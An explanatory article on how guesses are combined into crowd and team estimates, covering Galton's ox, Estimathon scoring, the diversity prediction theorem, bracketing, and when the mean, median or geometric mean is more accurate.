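# Team and crowd estimation: how guesses are combined, and when groups guess better than individuals

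## What is a crowd estimate, and how does Estimathon work?

A crowd estimate is the result of applying a fixed rule, such as taking the average, to guesses that people made without discussing them. A team estimate is the number that a small group agrees on after discussion. Both are ways to estimate a number that nobody present knows, such as the weight of an ox or the population of a city. Crowd estimates are often closer to the truth than most of the guesses behind them. Researchers study why this happens, when the method fails, and whether discussion helps or hurts. Statisticians call combining guesses by a rule forecast combination, but most other people know it as the wisdom of crowds, after James Surowiecki's 2004 book of that name.

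### The ox at Plymouth

Surowiecki's book opens with a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence for a numbered card and wrote down what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards, set aside 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. He thought they were excellent data because the fee deterred practical jokers and the prizes gave everyone a reason to try. Galton (1907) reported in *Vox Populi* that the middle guess was 1,207 lb and the true weight was 1,198 lb, so the crowd's estimate was 9 lb, or 0.8 per cent, too high.

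All three weights are slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found a letter among Galton's working papers in which the organiser gave the dressed weight as 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, or 1,197 lb. The middle guess, the 394th of 787, was 1,208 lb, so it was 11 lb too high, about 0.9 per cent. Galton gave the correct 11 lb difference in a letter to his nephew, but in his draft he had miscopied the weight as 1,198. The subtraction no longer worked, and whoever corrected it changed the last digit of the wrong number. Galton repeated the wrong figures in his memoirs a year later, and Surowiecki still used 1,198 in 2004.

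The middle guess, with as many guesses above it as below, is called the median. Galton chose it because he was thinking about votes. A reader, R. H. Hooker, wrote to the journal *Nature* wishing for the mean, or ordinary average, and Galton (1907) gave it in *Ballot Box* as 1,197 lb. He may not have calculated it himself. Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry *Lodge, Sir Oliver Joseph* lists letters in which Lodge, a physicist, asked Galton for the mean, along with calculations by G. T. Preece, a junior lecturer in mathematics. The mean was exactly right, but readers couldn't have known that because the ox's weight had been printed as 1,198 lb. The choice between mean and median hardly matters for an ox, but it matters a good deal for quantities that people misjudge by factors of ten.

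In the worksheet that Wallis reproduces, exactly one entrant guessed the ox's weight of 1,197 lb, so the retelling in Vice, in which no one did, is wrong. With the guesses ranked from lowest to highest, the winner was 353rd, so 352 people guessed too low and 434 too high. The low guesses missed by more on average, and the errors cancelled out in the mean. Half of the entrants were off by at least 35 lb, and going by Galton's table of percentiles, only about one in nine came within 11 lb, the error of the median. Someone who knew nothing about cattle could have matched the winner by averaging all the cards. This was only one ox, though, and luck must have helped make the mean correct to the pound.

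### Error, bias and independence

A guess is a single number given in answer to a question that has a true numerical answer. Its error is the guess minus the truth. This difference works well for guesses of an ox's weight in pounds, but poorly for quantities that people hardly know. McDaniel College's *Estimathon* describes a student contest with a question about the number of steps in the longest staircase in the world. The contest's answer was 11,674. Somebody who guesses a tenth of that is about 10,500 steps too low, and somebody who guesses ten times as many is about 105,000 steps too high, yet both are wrong by a factor of ten. The log error, which is the logarithm of the guess divided by the truth, is equal in size for both. In base ten, it is −1 for the low guess, +1 for the high guess, and 0 for a correct answer.

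Bias is the part of the error that guessers share on average, so averaging their guesses cannot remove it. If every visitor at Plymouth had misread the card and written down the weight of the living animal, another thousand cards would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong weight. In fact, the errors at Plymouth averaged out to zero.

Guesses are independent when knowing one person's error gives no clue to another's. The guesses Galton studied were probably not independent. In a letter to *Nature*, F. H. Perry-Coste suspected that most people who enter such contests are butchers, farmers or others who work with cattle, and that many of them enter often, compare notes afterwards and correct their next guesses. He knew of a butcher's son, not yet thirteen, whose father had trained him into one of the best judges in the district. If the father habitually overestimated the weight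 of a certain build of animal, the boy probably did too, and their two guesses would then provide less information than two independent guesses, however skilled they both were.

Perry-Coste argued that a crowd of experts is no guide to the judgment of ordinary voters. Galton replied that some 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts, and that the wildest guesses looked like those of amateurs. But he admitted that he had no facts to test this with, and suggested that future cards include a line for the entrant's occupation. This is the most famous crowd in the field, but nobody can now check how expert its members were or whether they guessed independently.

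### The rules of Estimathon

Estimathon is a contest in which small teams answer questions of this sort within a time limit. Jane Street, a quantitative trading firm, runs it mainly at universities and mathematics meetings. The name is the firm's trademark, according to VCU's *Estimathon* (2025), a student chapter's announcement. The firm was still running the contest for students in October 2025, when Oxford Mathematical Institute (2025) advertised an Estimathon evening.

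Jane Street's flyer *Oxford vs. Cambridge Estimathon!* (2021) describes the usual format, in which teams of up to six have 30 minutes to work on 13 problems. Some problems are trivia, such as how many 747s Boeing ever built, and others are mathematics. The Mathematical Association of America's programme for its MathFest meeting lists both "How many prime numbers have distinct digits?" and the weight of the Eiffel Tower under the name Fermi problems, the common term for questions that people answer by rough reasoning from things they know.

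Teams submit ranges rather than single guesses. Each range has a lower and an upper bound, both positive, and is meant to contain the answer. A team gets 18 answer slips for the 13 problems, which leaves five for revisions if it answers every problem. Only the last slip for a problem counts, even if it is wrong and an earlier one was right. A scoreboard often shows each team's standing during the game.

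A range is good if it contains the true answer. The final score is

(10 + the sum, over the good ranges, of max/min rounded down) × 2^(13 − number of good ranges)

and the lowest score wins. The division in the bracket makes the cost of a range depend on proportion, as log error does: 20 to 40 costs the same as 20 million to 40 million. The power of two is the penalty for problems that a team missed or left blank, each of which doubles the multiplier. The 10 looks arbitrary but has a job. Dylan Kane, who has run the game with students and whose account appears in Math with Bad Drawings' *Humility*, points out that without it a team with every answer wrong would score zero, and so would win. With it, a team that hands in nothing scores 10 × 2^13, or 81,920. The best possible score is 23, for 13 good ranges whose upper bounds are all less than twice their lower bounds.

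A smaller contest with three problems and five slips illustrates the arithmetic. Its multiplier is 2^(3 − number of good ranges). Teams estimate the number of steps in the staircase (11,674), traffic signals in New York City (12,460), and Hampshire College alumni (12,356). The second problem comes from *Estimathon!*, a set of classroom slides, and the third from the college's *Hampshire's First Estimathon*.

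| Slip | Range | Result | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 10 × 8 = 80 |
| Traffic signals | 8,000 to 20,000 | Good; 2.5 counts as 2 | (10 + 2) × 4 = 48 |
| Alumni | 10,600 to 13,250 | Good; 1.25 counts as 1 | (10 + 2 + 1) × 2 = 26 |
| Staircase | 2,000 to 6,000 | Wrong | 26 |
| Staircase again | 5,000 to 15,000 | Good; counts as 3 | (10 + 2 + 1 + 3) × 1 = 16 |
| Traffic signals again | 10,000 to 12,000 | Wrong, and replaces a good range | (10 + 1 + 3) × 2 = 28 |

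With its last slip, the team tried to save a single point in the bracket and ended up twelve points worse off. The right width for a range depends on how sure the team is.

Teams also have only a little over two minutes per problem. Andy Niedermaier, a Jane Street trader who moderated a high-school contest, said that newcomers can end up working on minute details that hardly affect their score (tjTODAY, *Varsity Math Team hosts Estimathon with Jane Street*). Jane Street means the choice of how to spend the time to be hard. In its event description on Prosple, *Estimathon!* (2021), the firm describes a balance between quick, rough estimates and more refined ones.

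Schools and colleges change the details freely:

- McDaniel College kept the 13 questions, 18 slips and 30 minutes, and allowed calculators but no online searches.
- Hampshire College mixed students, staff and faculty in teams of six.
- Kane's version has 10 questions, 20 guesses and teams of four to eight.
- The *Estimathon!* slides have 8 problems and 12 slips.
- Liang and Liu (2024), in *Advanced 1 Competition Winter 2024*, a handout for a mathematics circle at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), set 14 problems in an hour and ban calculators. They leave the 13 in the formula, so that a fourteenth good range would halve the multiplier once more.

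Kane and the classroom slides also round the ratio up instead of down, so a range of 10,000 to 16,000 counts as 2 and only an exact answer can count as 1. Under the usual rule, that range counts as 1, the same as an exact answer.

Another UCLA handout, Mark's *Estimathon* (2024), which has 16 problems and a 45-minute limit, misprints the ratio as min/max. The ratio then rounds down to zero whenever the two bounds differ, so a wide range carries no penalty. A team could write "a billionth to a trillion trillion" on every slip and score 10, beating a team that gave all 16 answers exactly, which would score 26. The source file of a later version has the correct ratio, max/min.

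### Crowds, teams and people who change their minds

The ox contest had no teams, so Galton's result doesn't necessarily apply to an Estimathon team. Galton computed the crowd estimate himself by applying a rule to the guesses on the entrants' cards, and no entrant had to agree to the estimate or even hear of it.

By talking, a team can combine its members' knowledge in a way that averaging their guesses cannot. Hampshire College explains the game with the alumni range in the table: a student may know that 200 to 250 people graduate each year, a member of staff may know that the college is 53 years old, and multiplying gives 10,600 to 13,250. Neither person has both facts, so averaging their private guesses could not do this. But a team need not talk much, and its answer may be one person's guess. A member of the winning team at the high-school contest told tjTODAY that they had divided the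 problems by who knew what, and that one friend, who was into number theory, had calculated an answer.

People can also make a guess, see what others guessed, and then revise their own. Researchers call what they see of others' guesses social information. They don't have to agree, and each person still ends with their own guess. The revised guesses can still be averaged into a crowd estimate, but they may no longer be independent. Revising can also affect the accuracy of the average differently from the accuracy of each person's guess.

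The Estimathon scoreboard gives teams performance feedback, which is any information guessers see about how accurate they or others have been. At McDaniel College, runners carried slips to the front of the room, heard "wrong" or "correct", and watched the scores change on a projected spreadsheet. A team that hears "wrong" learns that the answer lies outside its range, which helps a lot if it has slips left. The scores also show how far ahead its rivals are, but not the numbers they wrote down.

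There seems to be no controlled study of Estimathon itself. Published material consists of rules, invitations and reports of single events, and one event is not enough to tell why a team scored well. At McDaniel College, for example, the only pair beat five teams of three, but they may have known more, chosen better interval widths, used their slips more wisely or been lucky. The evidence on how teams and crowds perform comes from experiments on similar tasks, in which people guess quantities alone, in small groups, or after seeing others' guesses.

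## Why does averaging guesses reduce error?

Averaging reduces error because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. A short formula gives the exact amount that cancels, based on how far apart the guesses are.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, imagine four people who guess the height of the Eiffel Tower as 100, 200, 500 and 800 m. The true height in their example is 324 m. The mean guess is 400 m, which is 76 m too high but closer than any of the four guesses. The best of those, 200 m, is 124 m too low.

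| Guess (m) | Error | Squared error | Distance from the mean | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −224 | 50,176 | −300 | 90,000 |
| 200 | −124 | 15,376 | −200 | 40,000 |
| 500 | +176 | 30,976 | +100 | 10,000 |
| 800 | +476 | 226,576 | +400 | 160,000 |
| **Average** | +76 | 80,776 | 0 | 75,000 |

The average in the last column, 75,000, is the variance of the guesses, a standard measure of how spread out they are. The squared error of the mean is 76 × 76, or 5,776, which equals 80,776 − 75,000.

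### The diversity prediction theorem

The same subtraction works for any set of guesses:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the guessers − variance of their guesses

Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, named this the diversity prediction theorem. To prove it, call the true answer t, one person's guess g, and the mean of all the guesses m. The person's error splits into two parts:

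g − t = (g − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(g − t)² = (g − m)² + 2(g − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average every term over all the guessers. The left side becomes their average squared error, and (g − m)² becomes the variance. The middle term disappears, because the distances above the mean and below it add up to zero. The last term is the same for everyone, so averaging doesn't change it. That leaves

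average squared error = variance + (m − t)²

and moving the variance to the other side gives the theorem.

The proof works for any value of t, whether or not it is the true answer. If the Eiffel Tower were 1,000 m tall, the mean of the four guesses would be 600 m too low, and the equation would still hold: 360,000 = 435,000 − 75,000. The theorem holds even for random numbers, so it doesn't imply that a crowd will be close to the truth. At Plymouth, where the mean guess equalled the ox's weight, the average squared error of the 787 guesses must have equalled their variance, but this doesn't explain why the mean was so accurate.

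The theorem guarantees that the squared error of the mean guess is never larger than the average of everyone's squared errors, because the difference between them is the variance of the guesses, which cannot be negative. The two are equal only if everyone gives the same guess. The average squared error is also what a person could expect from copying a guesser picked at random.

In *Making the Difference* (2007), Page illustrates the theorem with the 2005 NFL draft, in which American football teams take turns choosing new players. Seven forecasters had predicted when each of the top dozen players would go, and Page added up each forecaster's squared errors. The *Sporting News*, for example, predicted that Braylon Edwards would go seventh. He went third, which added 16 to its total. The forecasters' totals ranged from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3. The variance of their predictions was 102.9,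 so the mean forecast had a total of 34.4, less than half the best forecaster's 75. Page adds that a crowd won't always beat its best member.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived the identity before Page named it. Their paper, *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks, programs that learn to approximate a function from examples. Their version also covers weighted averages, in which some guesses count more than others. They called the variance "ambiguity" and pointed out that anyone can calculate it without knowing the right answer.

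Disagreement is therefore a useful warning that guesses are inaccurate. The variance can never exceed the average squared error, since the squared error of the mean would then be negative. Before looking anything up, the four people guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower could take the square root of their variance of 75,000 and learn that their typical miss (the square root of the average squared error) was at least 274 m. It was in fact 284 m. Close agreement doesn't show that guesses are accurate, because people can agree on a wrong number. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a million identical neural networks provide no more information than one.

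### Does spread matter as much as accuracy?

Page concludes that diversity matters just as much as individual ability, and calls this a mathematical fact. In one sense it is. Lowering the average squared error by 1,000 and raising the variance by 1,000 have the same effect on the squared error of the mean. But both quantities come from the same guesses, and changing a guess usually changes both. Here is what happens when one of the four people changes their guess:

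| Change | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean | Miss of the mean (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,776 | 75,000 | 5,776 | 76 |
| 200 becomes 300 | 77,076 | 66,875 | 10,201 | 101 |
| 800 becomes 900 | 107,076 | 96,875 | 10,201 | 101 |
| 200 becomes 100 | 89,476 | 86,875 | 2,601 | 51 |

Changing the guess from 200 m to 300 m makes that person much more accurate but the crowd less accurate, because the old guess, though too low, offset two guesses that were too high. The mean, now 425 m, is still more accurate than the average guesser but no longer more accurate than the best one, who misses by only 24 m.

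Changing a guess from 800 to 900 increases the spread but makes the crowd's estimate worse, because the average squared error rises by more than the variance. The estimate improves when a guess changes from 200 to 100, which also increases the spread but raises the variance by more than the average squared error. More spread helps only if the average squared error rises by less than the variance.

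Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the theorem. (The paper's main target is another theorem, by Lu Hong and Page, about teams that solve problems.) If the average individual error is zero, everybody is right and so is the mean. No amount of variance guarantees an accurate mean, and since the average squared error is at least as large as the variance, a crowd with a huge variance must contain some very bad guesses. Page seems to be right about the formula, but it seems a poor guide to recruiting. Someone who adds a person with unusual views to a team cannot tell from the theorem whether the gain in variance will outweigh the loss in individual accuracy.

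Krogh and Vedelsby ran into this trade-off when they tried to make networks disagree. They used 200 examples to train five networks to imitate a square wave, a function that jumps back and forth between two values. They withheld a different batch of examples from each network so that each would learn something slightly different, but having fewer examples to learn from raised each network's own error. When they withheld 40 examples from each network, the error of the average was about the same as when they withheld none. In other versions of the experiment, this error sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and they could not say when to expect an improvement.

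With people, however, deliberately adding error can improve accuracy. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* (Navajas and colleagues, 2024) reports that crowds became more accurate when people were encouraged towards opinions that were wrong in different directions.

### Bracketing

The gain from averaging is easier to see with only two guessers. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) introduced the term "bracketing" for cases where one guess is too high and the other too low.

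Suppose one person's guess is 20 too high and another's is 10 too low. Their average miss is 15, but the mean of their guesses is only 5 too high. If the guesses are instead 20 too high and 10 too high, the average miss is still 15, and the mean is also 15 too high. The individual errors are the same size in both cases, but averaging reduces the error only when one guess is too high and the other is too low.

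| Misses | Average miss | Miss of the mean | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 and −10 | 15 | 5 | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| +20 and +10 | 15 | 15 | 250 | 25 | 225 |

Averaging reduces squared error even when both guesses fall on the same side of the truth. If they miss by 20 and 10, their mean squared error is 250, while their average misses by 15, for a squared error of 225. The error falls because squaring gives large misses more weight, and averaging removes the larger miss. If error is simply the distance from the truth, averaging gives no gain unless the guesses bracket the truth.

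Larrick and Soll state the general rule: if two people's guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth at least once, averaging their guesses must produce less error than the two people do on average, on any convex measure of error. A measure is convex if each extra unit of error adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before. Plain distance and squared error are both convex, but a prize for an exact answer is not. If one person is exactly right and the other is wrong, copying one of them at random wins the prize half the time, while averaging their guesses never wins it.

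Bracketing also explains why the mean is sometimes more accurate than every individual guess. If all the guesses are too high, the lowest one is at least as close to the truth as the mean, and the same goes for the highest guess when all are too low. So the mean can beat the best individual guess only if some guesses are too high and others are too low.

Averaging can be worthwhile even if two guesses only sometimes bracket the truth, meaning that one is too high and the other too low. Suppose that one person always misses by 20 and another by 10, and that their guesses bracket the truth on half of the questions. The mean of their guesses misses by 5 on those questions and by 15 on the rest, or 10 on average. Always picking the closer guess would also miss by 10, but it would require knowing which person was closer. Larrick, Mannes and Soll note in *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of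 Crowds* that guesses with independent errors are more likely to bracket the truth, whereas people who share a bias tend to miss on the same side.

Jack Soll demonstrates the effect in class by asking how many dollars' worth of nickels fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. The answer is $69, and *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that the class's guesses average $70. One person's guess misses by $45 on average, while the average of two people's guesses misses by $35. If no pair had included one guess above $69 and one below, pairs would also have missed by $45 on average.

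### Why people distrust averages

Larrick and Soll suspected that many people wrongly believe averaging gives only average accuracy, so that the mean of a good guess and a bad guess is a middling guess. This mistake was common in all three of their experiments, in which people reasoned from summary data, from specific instances, and about the idea in general.

The belief that the mean guess is no more accurate than the average person is correct when the guesses miss on the same side. If two guesses miss by +20 and +10, their mean misses by 15, which is also the average person's miss. The belief is wrong when guesses bracket the truth, with some too high and others too low. People made this mistake less often when they saw or assumed more bracketing, and when bracketing was made easier to notice. A fourth experiment traced the mistake to faulty rules of inference and difficulty reasoning through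 the possible cases.

Larrick and Soll add that people may get few chances to learn that averaging helps. Everyday experience probably doesn't teach them much, because a person who averages two guesses and then learns the answer will often find that one of the two was closer than the average. To see the benefit, they would need to record how the average compared with the guess they would have picked over many questions, which few people do.

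*Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* (Mannes, 2009) describes studies in which participants rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones, so people don't seem to distrust groups as such. Their distrust seems to start when they see actual guesses that disagree. Soll, Larrick and Bruce Mei asked people to imagine owning a retail company and gave them four consultants to predict its value. People who saw only the consultants' fields of expertise said they would rely more on a varied group, while those who saw only the predictions put more trust in consultants who gave similar answers. Disagreement put them off, even though averaging can cancel errors only when guesses differ.

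Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people who make a guess and then hear someone else's tend either to choose one of the two or to average them. Averaging was more effective when they compared the two strategies with a model that accounts for how accurate the two people are, how much their errors overlap, and how likely someone is to pick the more accurate person.

Minson and colleagues (2011) point out that refusing to average hurts accuracy most when the guesses bracket the truth. If two people miss by +20 and −10, their own guesses are off by 15 on average, while the average of their guesses is off by only 5. If they miss by +20 and +10, the error is 15 either way, so they lose nothing on average by keeping their own guesses. They can't tell which situation they are in until they learn the answer.

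### Who should give way to the average?

People are sometimes right to trust their own guess over the average. *The Error of Crowds*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the idea that the theorem supports modesty, meaning that people who disagree with the average opinion should defer to it. The theorem compares the mean only with the average guesser, and some people have good reason to think they are better than that. In the version of the Eiffel Tower example with guesses of 100, 300, 500 and 800 m, the person who guessed 300 m would miss by 101 m instead of 24 m if they adopted the mean. An engineer who had worked on the tower would be right to ignore the other three guesses. But the person who guessed 800 m may have felt just as sure, and adopting the mean would cut their miss from 476 m to 101 m. Confidence alone is a weak reason to reject the average, and a record of accurate guesses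 on similar questions would be a better one.

The mean can also beat the average guesser and still be far off, because one terrible guess raises the average guesser's error too. Suppose the four guesses are 310, 320, 330 and 1,000 m. Their mean is 490 m, which is 166 m too high. The theorem still holds (27,556 = 114,306 − 86,750), and the mean easily beats the average guesser. But three of the four people missed by less than 15 m and would have done far better to keep their own guesses. The median of the four guesses is 325 m, which is only 1 m off.

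## Which average of the guesses should be used?

Whether the median or the mean is more accurate depends on how the guesses are spread around the truth, which varies with the question. For guesses of 310, 320, 330 and 1,000 m, the median is much closer to the truth than the mean, but at Plymouth the mean was closer to the weight of the ox. Suppose five people guess 2,000, 5,000, 9,000, 20,000 and 100,000. These invented guesses illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence that any rule is accurate.

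The mean of the five guesses is 27,200 and the median is 9,000. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of their product, is about 11,200. Averaging the logarithms of the guesses and converting the result back gives the same number. A trimmed mean drops the same number of guesses from each end and averages the rest. Dropping the lowest and highest guesses here gives a trimmed mean of about 11,300.

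### How the averages treat extreme guesses

Each average minimises a different measure of distance from the guesses. The median minimises the total distance. Raising the estimate from the median, 9,000, to 9,001 moves it one unit closer to two of the guesses and one unit further from the other three, so the total goes up. Lowering it to 8,999 also raises the total.

The mean minimises the total squared distance to the guesses, and the distances below and above it balance. Here the four lower guesses fall short of 27,200 by a total of 72,800, and the guess of 100,000 exceeds it by the same amount. The geometric mean minimises the total squared distance between logarithms, so it measures distance by ratio, as log error does. The trimmed mean also minimises squared distance, but only to the guesses that remain after trimming.

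The table shows what happens if somebody adds a zero to the highest guess by mistake, or leaves a zero off the lowest.

| Rule | Original guesses | 100,000 becomes 1,000,000 | 2,000 becomes 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27,200 | 207,200 | 26,840 |
| Median | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Geometric mean | 11,200 | 17,800 | 7,100 |
| Trimmed mean | 11,300 | 11,300 | 11,300 |

The extra zero makes the mean more than seven times as large, while the missing zero hardly affects it. Both mistakes change the geometric mean by the same factor, one raising it and the other lowering it. Absurdly high guesses therefore distort the geometric mean less than they distort the mean, but absurdly low ones distort it more, and a single guess of zero makes it zero.

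The median and the trimmed mean resist both mistakes because they ignore how far out the extreme guesses are. They also lose useful information when those guesses are honest and informative. If errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the median of a large crowd needs about 157 guesses for every 100 the mean needs to be equally steady. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, likewise states that the mean usually varies less from sample to sample, but the median is more stable when wild values are likely.

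The blog post *Surowiecki's Levy and Peart's Mistake* points out another limit of the median. With an odd number of guesses, the median is one of the guesses, so, unlike the mean, it can never be more accurate than the best guess in the crowd.

### Why guesses of large quantities are lopsided

When people guess a large number, most guesses usually bunch at the low end and a few are far higher. The logarithms of the guesses are much more symmetrical. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the guesses are lognormal.

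One explanation is that people perceive quantities in ratios. According to the Weber–Fechner law of perception, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so 1,000 and 2,000 beans seem about as different as 10,000 and 20,000. Errors would then be ratios too, and people would be as likely to guess half the true number as double it. Arithmetic may also contribute, because people who reach a guess by multiplying several rough numbers also multiply the errors in them. The logarithms of those errors add up, and sums of many independent errors tend towards a normal distribution.

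Galton knew this argument long before he saw the ox. In 1879 he published *The geometric mean in vital and social statistics* with Donald McAlister, who supplied the mathematics. Pearson, in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, quotes Galton as saying that the usual law of error was incorrect for many "vital and social phenomena", including those that the Weber–Fechner law governs.

The guesses at Plymouth, however, were lopsided in the other direction. Galton wrote that it was as if the competitors had first made normally distributed errors, then magnified the negative ones and shrunk the positive ones. He could not explain why. Farmers know the narrow range an ox's weight falls in, so a guess was unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

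Even for large numbers, the lognormal distribution only approximates the spread of guesses. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence and estimation accuracy*, asked 216 people to estimate 42 quantities, from the number of marbles in a jar to the number of stars in the Milky Way. They modelled the log guesses for each question with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal one. In a large crowd, the median is the most precise way to locate the centre of log guesses that follow a Laplace distribution, whereas the geometric mean is most precise when they are normal.

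Both rules only find the centre of the guesses, which tends to be too low for large quantities. In *Crowd control*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) call this underestimation a prime bias in human judgment and try to reduce it by choosing which guesses people see. A possible cause is that perceived quantity grows more slowly than actual quantity, so twice as many beans look like less than twice as many.

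The two effects push the mean in opposite directions. For a lognormal crowd,

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the guesses, a measure of how widely they spread. If σ is 1, the mean is about 1.65 times the median. A crowd with no bias on the log scale would therefore have an accurate median and a mean that is 65 per cent too high. If the crowd's guesses are biased low, the median is too low, and the mean may be too high, too low or right by luck.

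### Correcting the guesses for a known bias

In *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds* (2018), Kao, Berdahl and colleagues measured both effects with jars of gumballs and beads. They recruited 812 people in Princeton and Santa Fe and showed each of them one jar, which held 54, 139, 659, 5,897 or 27,852 objects. The jar of 659 had 602 guessers, and each of the other jars had between 36 and 69. There was no time limit, and the closest guess for each jar won money.

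The guesses were roughly lognormal for every jar. A statistical test did detect a departure from that shape for the jar of 659, but with 602 guesses even a small departure would show up. Two straight lines summarised how the guesses changed with the true number of objects, J:

average of the log guesses = 0.87 × ln J + 0.68

σ = 0.16 × ln J − 0.30

The 0.87 means that doubling the number of objects multiplied the typical guess by only about 1.83. The second line means that people disagreed more about fuller jars, even in proportion to the number of objects. Putting the five true numbers into the lines gives these crowd estimates:

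| Objects in the jar | Median | Mean | Halfway between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 63 (18% high) | 67 (24% high) | 65 (21% high) |
| 139 | 144 (4% high) | 163 (17% high) | 154 (11% high) |
| 659 | 559 (15% low) | 735 (12% high) | 647 (2% low) |
| 5,897 | 3,765 (36% low) | 6,813 (16% high) | 5,289 (10% low) |
| 27,852 | 14,533 (48% low) | 35,549 (28% high) | 25,041 (10% low) |

The lines smooth over the differences between jars. The median of the actual guesses was too low for four of the five jars, and the mean was too high for four. Kao and colleagues found that neither was consistently more accurate.

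Because the bias follows a pattern, it can be undone. A median can be corrected by taking its natural logarithm, subtracting 0.68, dividing by 0.87 and converting back. If the five invented guesses were about a jar of beads, this would raise their median from 9,000 to about 16,000. The corrected mean uses both lines and would fall from 27,200 to about 21,700. The mean would then be about a third larger than the median, instead of three times as large. The last of the three corrections, a maximum-likelihood method, uses every guess to find the number of objects that would make the observed guesses most probable.

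Kao and colleagues compared these three corrections with five standard rules: the mean, the median, the geometric mean, a trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom tenth of guesses, and the number halfway between the mean and median. In 10,000 simulated crowds, each correction beat each standard rule 58 to 78 per cent of the time. But the simulated guesses came from the same two lines that the corrections assume, which gave the corrections an advantage.

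In a harder test with real guesses, the researchers drew ten guesses from one jar and fitted new lines to all the remaining guesses. According to the supplement by Kao and colleagues, the corrected median and the maximum-likelihood method still beat each of the five standard rules more than half the time, but never more than about 60 per cent. The corrected mean beat only three of the five.

These gains are modest. With real guesses, the corrections needed about 200 earlier guesses about similar jars before they outperformed the standard rules. In the simulations, the maximum-likelihood method needed only 20 earlier guesses to beat the median and the geometric mean, 55 to beat the mean and the trimmed mean, and 80 to beat the halfway number. The halfway number, which needs no earlier guesses, was therefore the hardest standard rule to beat, presumably because the mean's error and the median's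 error partly cancel.

The results differ for small groups. In simulations with four guessers and a jar of about 22,000 objects, the geometric mean was the least likely of eight rules to come within 40 per cent of the truth, but the most likely to come within 75 per cent. This is because, according to the fitted lines, its estimates for a jar that full centre on a number about 46 per cent too low, just outside the tighter limit, and are seldom far from that number. A team of four might therefore choose the geometric mean to avoid a very large error, but shouldn't use it if it needs a close answer.

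### Hooker against Galton

In a 1907 letter to *Nature*, Hooker argued for the mean solely on the grounds that it had come closer. He calculated the mean from the percentiles in Galton's table and got 1,196 lb, a pound below the mean of all the cards.

Galton answered that Hooker had missed his main point, which was about voting. If a group must settle on one number by majority, most members will think any number above the median too high and any number below it too low. Suppose the five invented guesses are the damages, in pounds, that five jurors want to award. Four of the five would call the mean of £27,200 too high. At the median of £9,000, two would want more and two would want less, so neither side could win a vote to change it. Galton had also complained that the mean gives "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", which *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of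 Pearson's biography, quotes with approval.

Galton's reply added that in a small group, removing one guess shifts the median by only half a place in the ranking but can change the mean a great deal. If the juror who wants £100,000 falls ill, the mean drops from £27,200 to £9,000, while the median drops from £9,000 to £7,000. Galton proposed that juries use the median to set damages and that councils use it to set grants of money. He had also devised a way to estimate the median without asking anyone for a figure. The chair names two sums and counts, by show of hands, how many people want less than the lower sum, more than the higher sum, or an amount in between. If opinions are normally distributed, these three counts are enough to calculate the median.

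Pearson agreed with Galton about juries but not about the ox. *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* argues that averaging almost any two percentiles equally far from the median estimates the middle more precisely than the median itself does. By Wallis's count, a quarter of the entrants guessed 1,162 lb or less and a quarter guessed 1,236 lb or more. The average of those two figures is 1,199 lb, only 2 lb too high, which fits Pearson's argument. But Wallis notes that dropping more and more guesses from both ends moves the mean away from the correct weight and towards the median.

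The average Hooker preferred was more accurate, but the comparison covered only one ox. Galton's main argument for the median was that no majority would object to it as too high or too low, and that would hold even if the median had been 100 lb off. A fair vote and an accurate estimate are different goals. A jury may care more about a fair vote, but someone who wants to know what an ox weighs has no reason to care whether a majority would object to the answer.

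### Scales, strategy and sums that don't add up

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, mostly side with Galton. They repeat his majority argument and add that the mean can depend on the scale of measurement. Temperatures can be converted between Celsius and Fahrenheit before or after averaging with the same result. But averaging experts' estimates of an earthquake's severity gives different results on an ordinary scale and a logarithmic one, and if the choice of scale is arbitrary, so is the average. The five invented guesses average 27,200 on an ordinary scale and 11,200 on a logarithmic one. Their median is 9,000 on both, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the guesses.

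Using the mean also gives people a reason to exaggerate. A juror who sincerely wants £100,000 can write £464,000, and the mean of the five figures becomes £100,000. The same lie doesn't change the median. That juror could change the median only by writing a figure below £9,000, which would move it the wrong way. Dietrich and List prove that nobody acting alone can pull the median towards their own view by misreporting that view. This matters for damages and budgets, where people care what the group's number is. The visitors at Plymouth had no such reason to exaggerate, since they won prizes for their own guesses, not the crowd's.

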